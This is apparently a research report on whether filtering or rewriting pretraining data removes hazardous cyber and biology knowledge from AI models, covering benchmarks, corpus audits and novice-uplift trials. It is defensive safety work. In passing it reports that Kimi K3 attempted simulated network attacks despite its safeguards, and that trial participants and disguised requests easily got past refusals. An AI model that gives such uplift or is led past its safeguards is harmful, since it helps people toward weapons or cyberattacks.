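Moonshot's test gives the model a program's code, which contains the program's flaws. To solve a task, the model has to read the code, work out where the program might mishandle unusual input, try something and learn from the result. Programmers do much the same when they fix bugs, so a developer who removes security tutorials from the training data but keeps general programming material leaves in most of what the model needs.

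Stored facts are even less useful here because the test uses recent flaws, and the training data probably contained little about them. Deleting hacking data might have a larger effect on a test of old, well-documented flaws, where a model could recall the answer.

The best evidence that general skill matters is the improvement from K3 to the released model. The score rose 48 points even though Moonshot had removed security data from both later stages. The version that kept the data gained 57 points, so the released model achieved about five-sixths of that gain without it. Ordinary coding and longer practice at multi-step tasks could explain much of the improvement, though some security material may have gotten through the filter, and Moonshot hasn't said how it identified the material to remove.

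K3 itself is a possible counterexample, because it did well on general benchmarks but poorly on exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a speculative explanation, based on a US official's accusation that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced requests about hacking, so those outputs would contain little about hacking. If that is right, a model can program well and still lack something it would have learned from security data. But K3.1 Pro then improved enormously with the security data removed, so a shortage of such data can't have been a lasting obstacle.

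K3 also had substantial hacking ability. In tests by the British and American governments' AI institutes, published by NIST, the US standards agency, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated corporate network. The most capable American models averaged 28.5. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

To separate general skill from knowledge left over from pretraining, a developer would have to pretrain one model with security text and one without, then give both the same later training. Small models would cost far less to train than large ones, but they would probably fail every exploit task, which would make the comparison useless.

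So K_original and K_deleted may be close for hacking, which would make the claim about rewriting less important. A rewritten tutorial would still contain working code, but a model that never saw the tutorial might be able to write that code anyway.

### gpt-oss and its biology score

gpt-oss-120b is an open-weight model from OpenAI. The OpenAI documentation that Fortune quoted mentions filtering hazardous biosecurity knowledge out of its training data. Yet in Meta's tests the model answered 86.3% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, level with Llama 4 Maverick at 86.4%.

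These two facts don't establish that the filter failed. WMDP leaves out the most sensitive questions, so a filter that removed only hazardous details could work perfectly and hardly change the score. The test also has well-known shortcuts, and Meta ran gpt-oss-120b at its highest reasoning setting, so the model may have worked out some answers that it had not stored.

More importantly, nobody outside OpenAI can compare gpt-oss-120b with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. Llama 4 Maverick is a poor substitute because it differs in size, data and later training. Without the filter, gpt-oss-120b might have scored 95% or 86.3%. Moonshot's comparison has faults, but its design is right.

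Meta's other results make it less likely that the high score is only an artefact of WMDP. SecureBio's tests of practical laboratory knowledge are harder to answer by elimination:

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 4 Maverick | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology, text-only questions | 40.7% | 27.3% | 22.0% |
| Working with human pathogens | 48.1% | 39.4% | 31.0% |
| Molecular biology | 47.4% | 41.8% | 33.0% |

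The margins of error for the two models are between 6 and 9 points, so the smaller leads could be due to chance. Still, gpt-oss-120b had the highest score of the four models Meta tested on all three tests. Despite the filtering, it still knew a lot of dual-use biology and could diagnose failed experiments better than the experts. None of these tests directly measures how much it knew of the hazardous core.

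Troubleshooting may also be the part of biology most like hacking, since a model can reason about why an experiment failed just as it can about why a program crashed. If so, filtering out particular protocols might hardly affect scores on tests like these.

### Models of DNA and proteins

Some models learn from biological sequences instead of prose. DNA sequences are written with four letters, and protein sequences with about 20, one for each kind of amino acid. A model trained on enough of these sequences can estimate how a mutation is likely to affect a protein, which is useful for designing medicines and could also help someone design a pathogen.

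Evo 2 is an open-weight model of DNA. *The time window before biological AI spreads* describes the model's training data as about 9 trillion letters from every domain of life. Evo 2's developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people, animals and plants. They report that this weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found the same weakness. They compared Evo 2's scores for mutations in human viruses with laboratory measurements from 16 datasets. The average rank correlation, ignoring its sign, was 0.034, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly and 0 that they were unrelated. A protein model trained with viral data did much better, but it also differs from Evo 2 in other ways, so the comparison can't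 show how much of the gap came from the omission.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) made a better comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained protein models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch, with and without viral proteins. During training, some of a protein's letters are hidden and the model has to predict them.

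Removing all viral proteins made every model worse at predicting the hidden letters in new viral proteins. Performance on other proteins hardly changed. The effect on predicting mutations depended on size. The table shows how much the correlation with laboratory measurements improved between the smallest model and the largest:

| Training data | Viral proteins | Other proteins |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | +0.196 | +0.232 |
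| No viral proteins | +0.071 | +0.231 |

The filtered models got almost the full benefit of greater size on non-viral proteins but only about a third of it on viral ones. Filtering also had a larger effect on larger language models.

Most of the average loss came from a single family of viruses, the one that the unfiltered models predicted best, and some other families were barely affected. Each model was trained only once, so small differences between model sizes are unreliable. Maiwald and colleagues stress that they measured performance on viral proteins, and that nobody can yet convert such scores into a risk of harm.

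They also varied how much data they deleted. In a 650-million-parameter model, removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans (0.11% of the data) raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and their close relatives (4.8% of the data) raised it by 0.161. The broader filter deleted about 42 times as much data for 1.6 times the effect. When the team removed only some families, the model got worse mostly on those families. A narrow deletion can therefore work if the model can't easily infer the missing material from the rest.

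However, researchers could use modest resources to restore much of the performance that both Evo 2 and the protein models lost because of the omitted training data.

Rewriting is not an option for these models because every token in a bare sequence is content, with no attitude to soften or anecdote to replace. Changing the letters corrupts the sequence. A developer could put a warning label in front of the sequence, as in conditional training, but the model would still learn to predict every letter after it.

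### Facts, skills and raw data

These cases suggest that deletion works best when a model can't easily reconstruct the missing material from the remaining data. A protein model can't learn much about one family of viruses from unrelated proteins, whereas a coding model can learn most of what it needs to exploit a program from ordinary programming. Written biology falls between the two, because a model can't infer an arbitrary quantity in a protocol from general science, but a lot of that science helps with troubleshooting.

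| Kind of knowledge | Example | Likely effect of deletion | Likely effect of a faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated facts | The quantities in a protocol | Large, if few other documents contain them | Leaves them in place |
| General skill | Finding a flaw in unfamiliar code | Small, unless the developer also gives up useful skills | Leaves it in place |
| Raw data | The sequence of a viral protein | Large for the deleted families | Not possible |

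The contrast may be partly due to differences between the experiments. Maiwald and colleagues kept viral proteins out of training from the start, while Moonshot removed security data only from later stages. Deleting security text from pretraining might reduce hacking ability by more than Moonshot measured.

The boundary between subjects is also blurry. Cybersecurity has isolated facts too, such as the details of a flaw in one version of one program, and a developer could delete those as easily as a quantity in a recipe. But these facts lose much of their value once people install the fix, while a working biological protocol can stay useful for decades. An attacker with a skilled model can also look for a new flaw.

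The claim about rewriting therefore matters most for written biology and chemistry, where a document can combine a specific procedure with prose worth keeping, and a developer can either delete the procedure or rewrite the text around it. A developer of open-weight models who wanted to greatly reduce hacking ability would probably have to sacrifice some programming ability, and deleting or rewriting a few tutorials would not avoid that loss.

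## Audits of training data: where procedural knowledge appears

Developers have to find hazardous text before they can delete or rewrite it. Most software for finding harmful text looks for hostile or obscene language. If the text most useful for making weapons mostly reads like a textbook, this software will miss it, and a model that rewrites only toxic pages will leave it unchanged. Several teams have sampled, searched or labelled the documents in large training sets, and their results partly show whether such text does read like a textbook.

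### What a biology filter removed

The most direct evidence is in an appendix to *Deep Ignorance*, which examines the documents that the filters removed from the last stage of training. Most came from a collection of scientific papers. In a small random sample, the papers were about biomedicine, public health and virology. The appendix includes two of them, abstracts about Crohn's disease and hepatitis B written in the neutral style of medical journals. A model that rewrites toxic text would have nothing to change in either abstract.

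The finding is partly circular. The filter learned what to look for almost entirely from scientific papers, so we would expect it to find papers. Papers were also plentiful because the team chose a science-heavy mixture, where they made up 31 million of the 89 million documents.

Ordinary web pages may hold more of this knowledge in total. In one version, the filter removed only documents that its classifier gave a probability of at least 0.5. It removed about 1.8 million documents (2.02%) in the last stage and 3.9 million web pages (0.94%) in the first. Some of those web pages were scientific papers.

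Many of the removed documents had nothing to do with weapons. News about the COVID-19 pandemic was a common false positive. The filter removed an article about oil prices and an encyclopedia entry on a basketball tournament that the pandemic had cut short. It also removed a programmer's question about hiding source code and some exercises in translating into French, perhaps because the classifier had trained only on English. The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on real training data because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

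Another reason for caution is that the filter learned from some of the papers used to write WMDP's biology questions. The filtered models' low scores therefore suggest that the filter removed text like the test's sources, but they don't show whether the most hazardous details are in papers too.

### Where ordinary procedures appear

Harmless procedures are easier to study. Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *How2Everything*, had a language model look for step-by-step instructions in web pages on 14 topics, from cookery to law. They chose the pages using a scheme from *Organize the Web* (2025), which labels a page's topic separately from its format, meaning its style, purpose and setting. They tested about 140,000 pages in each of six formats:

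| Format | Pages with a procedure | Pages left after quality checks |
|---|---|---|
| Tutorials | 87% | 24% |
| Question-and-answer forums | 49% | 18% |
| Encyclopedia-style articles | 35% | 17% |
| Personal blogs | 34% | 14% |
| Other non-fiction | 34% | 14% |
| Academic writing | 29% | 16% |

The checks discarded procedures with fewer than 5 or more than 15 steps, tasks that depend on a particular website or program, and lists whose steps could go in any order. Before the checks, tutorials were three times as likely as academic writing to contain a procedure, but afterwards they were only one and a half times as likely. A developer who looked for hazardous procedures only in how-to guides would therefore miss many places where procedures occur.

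These figures are about everyday tasks and don't measure how common weapons procedures are in any format. The academic pages also cover every kind of scholarship. Papers in experimental biology normally describe their methods, so probably more than 29% of them contain a procedure.

Chang and colleagues also offer a test of whether a text contains a working procedure. A language model compares the instructions with a reference version and looks for any failure that would stop someone from reaching the goal. One set of instructions for glazed nuts failed because it left out critical cooking times and didn't say when to take the lid off. An auditor could similarly check whether someone could do the job from a page in a training set.

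### What toxicity audits count

Mendu and colleagues distinguished toxic pages from topical ones, which discuss harm neutrally. They classed 4.1% of Common Crawl pages as toxic, and more than half of those were sexual. The other categories were hate and violence, ideological harm, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm such as extreme dieting.

None of the five harm categories covers weapons. The closest is illegal activities, where the examples of toxic pages include detailed guides to financial fraud. An openly malicious weapons manual would probably count as toxic under this heading, but a laboratory protocol from a virology journal would probably count as safe, because the safe class includes everything unrelated to the five harms. The 4.1% figure is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on hazardous knowledge. It includes material irrelevant to weapons, such as pornography,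 and leaves out most of the papers that the biology filter removed.

The figures for illegal activities also show what ordinary data cleaning does:

| Dataset | Toxic pages on illegal activities | Topical pages on illegal activities |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| C4 | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| FineWeb | 0.9% | 2.4% |

The share of toxic pages is about the same in all three datasets, but the share of neutral pages is four times as high in FineWeb as in the raw archive. If quality filters treat technical writing about weapons the way they treat neutral pages, cleaning a dataset increases the share of such writing.

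Even openly malicious pages are hard to count. In a set that experts had labelled, the method caught 77% of the toxic pages on illegal activities, but there were only 21 of these, so the standard error is about 9 percentage points.

Technical text may be even harder to classify. *SciHazard* (2026), a test of dangerous scientific answers from language models, argues that automated safety judges lack expertise in specialised subjects and rely on superficial cues. It doesn't cover training data, but a classifier for web pages could easily have the same weakness. It would then flag a news story full of alarming words and pass a dry page of methods.

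### Searching every document

A random sample can show roughly how common something is, but it will probably miss something rare. Suppose a dangerous bread recipe appeared on 200 of the 23.6 billion web pages in *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a public training set. Those 200 copies might be plenty for a model to learn from, but a random sample of a million pages would have less than a 1% chance of including one.

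A full-text index avoids this problem by covering every document. Like the index at the back of a book, it lists where each word occurs, giving every document that contains the word and the word's position there. To find "lemon curd", the software looks up both words and keeps the documents in which "curd" comes directly after "lemon". It can also allow a gap between the words, match misspelled words or require several terms at once.

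Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a multilingual dataset related to FineWeb. They also indexed English pages and searched some of them for common misinformation. A search for the false claim that vaccines cause autism returned both pages that promote it and pages that refute it, because both contain the search terms.

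An index doesn't record the author's attitude, which is no problem in a search for hazardous procedures, but it also doesn't show whether a page contains any steps. A search for "yeast" finds bread recipes, but also brewery reviews and medical advice. It also misses any recipe whose author wrote "leaven" instead.

A larger index covers much of the training data for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland. Altemir Mariñas, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Getting Your Indices in a Row*, indexed 8.6 trillion of its 15.2 trillion tokens, using less than 0.1% of the computing power that went into training the models. They then counted the documents that contained at least one term from each of three lists. The results for English were:

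| List | Number of terms | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Slurs and other abusive language | 592 | 1,246 million |
| Obscene words | 403 | 662 million |
| Chemicals with a possible link to weapons | 17 | 3 million |

Most of the matches were harmless. The most common terms on the first two lists were general words about sex, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues warn that removing every page with such words would severely damage a model. The chemical matches were mainly for widely known substances, on pages unrelated to making weapons.

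The software probably inflates some counts. Three terms account for 190 million of the 203 million French obscenity matches. One of them is "péter", a vulgar verb for breaking wind. The index ignores accents and capitalization, so a search for "péter" should also match the name Peter.

The team's search for chemical terms found about 1.5 million matches across seven European languages other than English, half as many as in English. Rare terms with a clear link to weapons also appeared in substantial numbers outside English. An audit or filter that handles only English would miss those pages.

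### Why counts may matter more than percentages

If an average page has 1,000 tokens, the 3 million English documents with a chemical term are only about 0.06% of the English web pages in the index. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues report counts rather than percentages because earlier research suggests that a model's learning depends on how many times a piece of information appears in its training data.

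If 300 pages in a billion-page training set contain the bread recipe and the developer adds 9 billion pages about other things, the recipe's share of the data falls to a tenth of what it was. A percentage would make the new dataset look ten times safer, but a model that trains on all of it still encounters the recipe 300 times.

Proportions probably also matter a little, as Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with junk data suggests. However, developers usually train larger models when they have more data. Larger models are better at recalling rare facts, which should offset some of the dilution.

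Audits should therefore report both the percentage and the count. The percentage shows how much text a filter would remove, and the count is a better guide to whether a model will learn what the text contains. The count should include near-copies, because an audit that counts a procedure once when 40 sites have posted it in slightly different words would badly underestimate the model's exposure.

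### Knowledge scattered through harmless documents

The audits so far have counted whole documents, which can miss short passages inside them. GPT-2, for example, accidentally learned some basic French from many scraps of French in English pages. In an example from Rathi and Radford, an English speaker admits that he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no fool. A filter that labels whole pages would correctly label this one English. Removing every page that contained such a scrap would also have removed a lot of good English text.

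Similarly, Grosse and colleagues (2023), whom Rathi and Radford cite, estimated how individual training tokens affect a model's output. They found that the effect varied substantially within a single document, so a few words can matter much more than the text around them.

However, French is relatively easy to learn from fragments, because its common words and constructions recur in almost any quotation and each fragment reinforces the others. Sentences about other subjects don't reinforce a quantity in a protocol in this way. The example is therefore better evidence that background knowledge, such as technical vocabulary and standard methods, can survive the removal of whole documents than that exact quantities can.

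A hazardous procedure could sit complete inside a long document on another subject, as a baker's recipe might in a travel article about Naples. If the recipe takes up only 80 of the article's 4,000 tokens, a classifier that judges the whole article may overlook it. *Deep Ignorance* reduced this risk by splitting long documents into pieces and removing a document if any piece scored above the threshold. But the pieces could be as long as 8,192 tokens, so the classifier would still have judged this article as a whole.

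The procedure could also be spread over several documents, with the amount of flour on one page, the rising time on another and the oven temperature on a third. None of these pages contains the recipe, so an auditor who judged them one at a time would correctly pass them all. A model trained on all three might still be able to put the recipe together.

Models may normally learn everyday tasks from many pages about similar tasks. When Chang and colleagues deliberately added their test material to a 7-billion-parameter model's training data, its score rose by only 3 points, presumably because it had already learned most of what it needed from such pages. Deleting the few sources for a rare procedure might remove much more knowledge, because the web has few pages about related procedures.

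### What public audits leave out

Public datasets come with more information about swearing than about dangerous instructions. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) describes an AI agent's audit of 26.5 million Slovak web pages. The data available for each page included its address, language scores and the number of words it shared with a profanity list, but nothing about hazardous knowledge. *Essential-Web v1.0* reports discarding pages with more than ten obscene words, unless the pages looked like maths or code. Its published quality rules include no check for hazardous instructions.

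Essential-Web labels every page by subject, using three-digit codes like those on library books, and by the kind of knowledge its author uses, with "procedural" as one of the options. A small model labelled all 23.6 billion pages in about a week on 512 processors. An auditor could use these labels to count the procedural pages in each branch of biology without opening any of them. But the procedural label covers any use of a discipline's methods, including school experiments, and no label marks whether a procedure is dangerous.

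Someone with the right expertise would have to judge that, and they could not publish everything they found, because attackers could use a public list of hazardous pages. The *Deep Ignorance* team considered the documents its filter had removed fairly harmless, but still decided not to release them. Publishing examples of slurs carries much less risk, which may be one reason public audits measure toxicity so much better than hazardous knowledge.

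A confidential audit could still publish totals. In the Slovak audit, a native speaker labelled samples of documents the agent had flagged, without being told why the agent had flagged them. Biosecurity experts could check samples of technical pages in the same way and report only how many contained a hazardous core, broken down by source type, language and tone. Any scheme for sorting biological data into risk tiers would need these counts.

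The experts would have to narrow the search first. If one technical page in 10,000 contained a hazardous core, they would need to read about 30,000 randomly chosen pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Choosing pages with a classifier would save most of that reading, but the experts would also need to check some pages it had not flagged. Otherwise, the audit would repeat the circularity in *Deep Ignorance* and find hazardous knowledge only in the kinds of text the classifier had learned to flag.

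## Trials with people: how much written knowledge helps a novice

Finding and deleting hazardous text is worthwhile only if a model that learned from it would help someone do what they otherwise couldn't. R, the share of knowledge that survives rewriting, measures only what models know. Using that knowledge also takes practical skill, judgement and a laboratory. Two studies from 2026 compared novices with and without models and got very different results.

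### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people in the summer of 2025. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. After everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models, 76 were randomly assigned to use only the internet. The other 77 also had the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

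The participants worked alone for 39 sessions of four hours each. They had five tasks: measuring tiny volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, joining pieces of DNA, producing a low-risk virus that can't replicate on its own, and measuring RNA. Staff set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The middle three tasks model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure of success was whether a participant completed all three.

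Four people with models succeeded (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is fragile because there were only nine successes, and two more in the model group would have reversed the order. The interval is also compatible with a substantial benefit, since its upper end would mean an increase from 6.6% to about 17%.

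The separate tasks are more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives these success rates:

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Joining DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

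None of these differences is statistically significant, though the one for cell culture is close (P = 0.059) and becomes significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. The model group also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. It was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team monitored, but the steps are not independent evidence, because anyone who fails an early step also misses the later ones.

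Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). They had chosen the trial's size expecting much higher success rates. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the three core tasks.

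### Written answers

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered the written and multiple-choice questions, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one long computer task each, either with models or without them.

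Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.22, which is an accuracy of 0.22/1.22, or 18%.

Novices scored 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test with models and 0.051 without. Their score with models was higher than the experts' average. These scores come from the ten non-scientists, so they are better evidence that a large effect is possible than of how large it would be in other people.

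The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar effect on another written task. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, it reports that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet (interval 2.8 to 7.9).

The exception among the eight tests was a long virology exercise, in which the internet group scored 0.582 and the model group 0.534. Zhang and colleagues treat these scores as equal. Both groups had received the published paper behind the exercise, so nobody had to search for it. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by the models make this result less reliable. If the result holds, a model that has learned a document adds little for someone who already has the document.

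### Why the results differ

The choice of models explains little of the gap between the two studies, because both used OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, although the laboratory group also got GPT-5 partway through. The gap doesn't come from different statistics either. On the odds scale that Zhang and colleagues use, the largest effect in the laboratory was about 1.8, for cell culture.

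Part of the difference comes from what is already online. A group with only the internet was bound to struggle with the Virology Capabilities Test, because its answers are not supposed to be online. But students all over the world learn cell culture, and many guides and videos explain it. More than half of the internet-only group succeeded at it, which left less room for a model to help.

The two groups also asked for help in different ways. A novice can paste a test question into a model, and the question is already in an expert's words and contains the relevant details. In a laboratory, the novice has to notice that something has gone wrong and describe it. Among the laboratory participants with models, 40% never uploaded a picture, and those who used the models more did no better at cell culture. Even on written questions, people often didn't get the best answers the models could produce.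 On a molecular biology test, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with several models scored 0.253.

Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the group with models rated it above any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that this is because tacit skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The ratings are participants' opinions, though, and several models together may have helped more than YouTube did.

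A study of hacking suggests that manual skill is only part of the explanation. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* also compared people with and without models. It found that models gave mostly insignificant gains in completing three whole attacks, and almost nobody in either group completed the harder ones. Hacking requires no laboratory technique, so novices may have trouble with any long task in which one mistake ruins the rest.

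### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Those who consider tacit skill the main barrier can point out that about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with the internet, 156 hours and a fully equipped laboratory. Half the participants also had AI models. Someone working alone would also have to obtain the materials and set up the laboratory, which the trial did not include. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, a large gap between protocol and execution would remain even if the written protocol were perfect.

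Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the term lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They distinguish "weak" tacit knowledge, which experts could write down but often don't, from "somatic" knowledge, which is in the muscles, and "communal" knowledge, which a team holds together. They also estimate how long each skill takes to learn:

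| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Running a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing undocumented failures | Years |

On this view, most people can learn the manual skills, and a dangerous result may not require all of the expert judgement. Jia and colleagues cite the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022, but this is weak evidence because those students had teachers and several years. The laboratory trial is better evidence. About four in five participants learned to measure liquids accurately, and Hong and colleagues concede that success at cell culture was much higher than they had expected for a task that depends on tacit skill.

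The participants' notes and conversations with the models also weaken the case that manual skill was the main obstacle. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the DNA task for the group with models. According to the participants' notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces of DNA in their last attempt and four more used the wrong method. The original count had made it look as if almost everyone had a good plan and most had failed at the bench, because 56 of the 60 people who requested materials were counted as requesting the right ones, yet only 12 succeeded. But many had requested a mix of right and wrong pieces.

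That leaves 29 people with a workable plan, of whom 12 (41%) succeeded, compared with 21% of the original 56. Choosing the pieces is a computational task that takes no manual skill, and the models often gave bad advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly worded questions. The 41% may overstate the participants' manual skill, because people who planned well may also have been better at lab work. Even so, 17 of the 29 failed. Bad advice and lack of practical skill both seem to have mattered.

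Models are also getting better at writing troubleshooting advice. AISI reports that they are now up to 90% better than human experts at giving such advice for laboratory experiments. In the bread recipe, "if the dough rips, knead it more" is weak tacit knowledge that a baker has written down. A model that supplies a lot of such advice gives a novice some of what a mentor would teach.

Choosing what to do next is harder. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave models the records that a real laboratory had at the time of a decision and compared their choices with the laboratory's. On 20 decisions, the two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the knowledge but had failed to apply it.

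### Evidence from newer models

Trials of 2026 models have mostly tested written plans. The participants in Anthropic's trial were biologists with PhDs, far from novices. They had 16 hours to write a virology protocol, which graders checked for 18 errors that would each make the procedure fail. Protocols written with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for the older Opus 4.5. No participant wrote a complete protocol. Each group had only 10 to 12 people, and the Opus 4.5 group had an extra day, so the smaller differences between groups are unreliable.

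Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes a stronger claim from AISI, that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model. Some of Active Site's novices succeeded without a model, so the important question is how many more succeed with one.

In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors says he thinks such trials may underestimate what models can do because participants are slow to learn to use the models. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. He proposes a new trial every six months, and Active Site intends to repeat its own. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that if a repeat found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused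 outbreak would be twice as high.

Automation could also lower the barrier. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, discusses a Chinese laboratory in which AI agents turn a plain-language request into an experiment and operate the equipment. The user needs less practical skill, but people still had to build the laboratory, prepare its chemicals and deal with breakdowns. Turner notes that the work doesn't show that novices could use such a laboratory to do anything dangerous.

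### What deletion could prevent

Neither trial compared a model trained on hazardous text with one trained without it, but the results limit how much deletion could achieve. Let s be the share of people who succeed at a task. Deletion prevents

s_original − s_deleted

where the labels refer to the model they use. If a filtered model is at least as helpful as no model, this can't exceed s_original − s_none, the whole uplift. That limit was about 14 percentage points for cell culture and 23 for the Virology Capabilities Test. For the three core tasks together, the estimate was slightly below zero, but the interval allows about 11 points. Deletion would prevent less than the limit, because a filtered model could still explain general biology and help a novice plan the work.

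Deleting a hazardous core would probably have changed few laboratory outcomes for complete novices using mid-2025 models. It may matter more for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that users with basic university-level biology may gain more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. They have also had some laboratory practice, so written details are more likely to be what they lack.

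Developers of open-weight models have another reason not to rely on the low success rates of 2025. METR accepts that a company could release a model and wait for the next trial, but only if the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards. An open-weight model stays available while its users become more skilled and other people build tools around it.

The computer-based study is also relevant to the choice between deleting hazardous text and rewriting it. Rewriting is mainly meant to make a model less willing to help, but 89.6% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Many of the questions looked like ordinary biology, so there may have been little to trigger a refusal, and a plain request for a weapon would be harder to get past the safeguards. But disguised requests can look just as ordinary, and then the model's knowledge matters more than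 its tendency to refuse.

If troubleshooting is a large part of what novices lack, deleting only the quantities and steps leaves much of the useful text behind. Deleting the troubleshooting advice as well might not be enough. In Active Site's task, a model could identify the right pieces of DNA by examining the sequences, without having stored the answer. If newer models do better at this because they reason better, deletion would not undo the improvement. Total uplift could then rise while deletion prevents a smaller share of it.

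A trial could measure that share by adding a third group that uses a filtered model. The researchers could choose a harmless subject, such as cell culture, and train the model without text about it. They would need about 190 people in each group, or 570 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one between 55% and 69%. The original trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million. The filtered model would also have to be good enough to help someone in a laboratory, and the small models used in most deletion experiments are not good enough.

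## Designing a pipeline that deletes a narrow core and rewrites the rest

Developers can apply deletion and rewriting to the same document. They can cut out the hazardous core, then rewrite whatever is left if its tone is harmful. The table sets out such a pipeline in order:

| Step | Tried or proposed |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the core with experts | Experts have sorted biological data by risk. A narrow definition for web text is a proposal. |
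| 2. Find it by content, not tone | Tried for weapons-related science and for medicine |
| 3. Delete passages or documents | Tried for whole subjects. Deleting only a core is a proposal. |
| 4. Rewrite the harmful text around it | Tried, but without removing a core first |
| 5. Check each rewrite for surviving core content | Tried for private information. A proposal for hazardous procedures. |
| 6. Test knowledge and disposition separately | Tried in fine-tuning. A proposal for pretraining on hybrid data. |

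None of the studies discussed so far combines all six steps. Maini and colleagues came closest, but they sorted pages with a safety score that could pass a hazardous protocol if it was politely worded.

### Defining the core

Experts first need to list what to delete, because an instruction such as "remove dangerous biology" would leave programmers to decide what is dangerous. If bread were dangerous, the list would include the recipe's nine quantities, its six steps and the tips for rescuing a failing loaf. Experts should also list what to keep, such as how yeast works and the history of baking.

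Biosecurity Data Levels are one way to draw the line narrowly. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, sort data into five levels by what an AI model could learn from them:

| Level | What a model could learn | Proposed access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everything not listed below | Open |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed, with logs |
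| 2 | Traits such as host range in viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users prove their identity |
| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect people | Approval for each use |
| 4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become more dangerous | Screening in advance |

Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data. At levels 3 and 4, approved researchers would run their code on a secure computer system and take away only results that had passed a check. Those results could include "non-actionable textual summaries" of potentially dangerous protocols. The summarised bread recipe, which lists ingredients but no quantities, is an example of a non-actionable summary.

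The levels wouldn't work as a filter for web text in their current form. They classify datasets such as laboratory measurements, and Bloomfield and colleagues would apply them only to new data, whereas a pretraining corpus is mostly old prose. But a developer can use the same method, which is to identify the abilities that worry experts, identify the data that would teach a model those abilities, and leave everything else alone.

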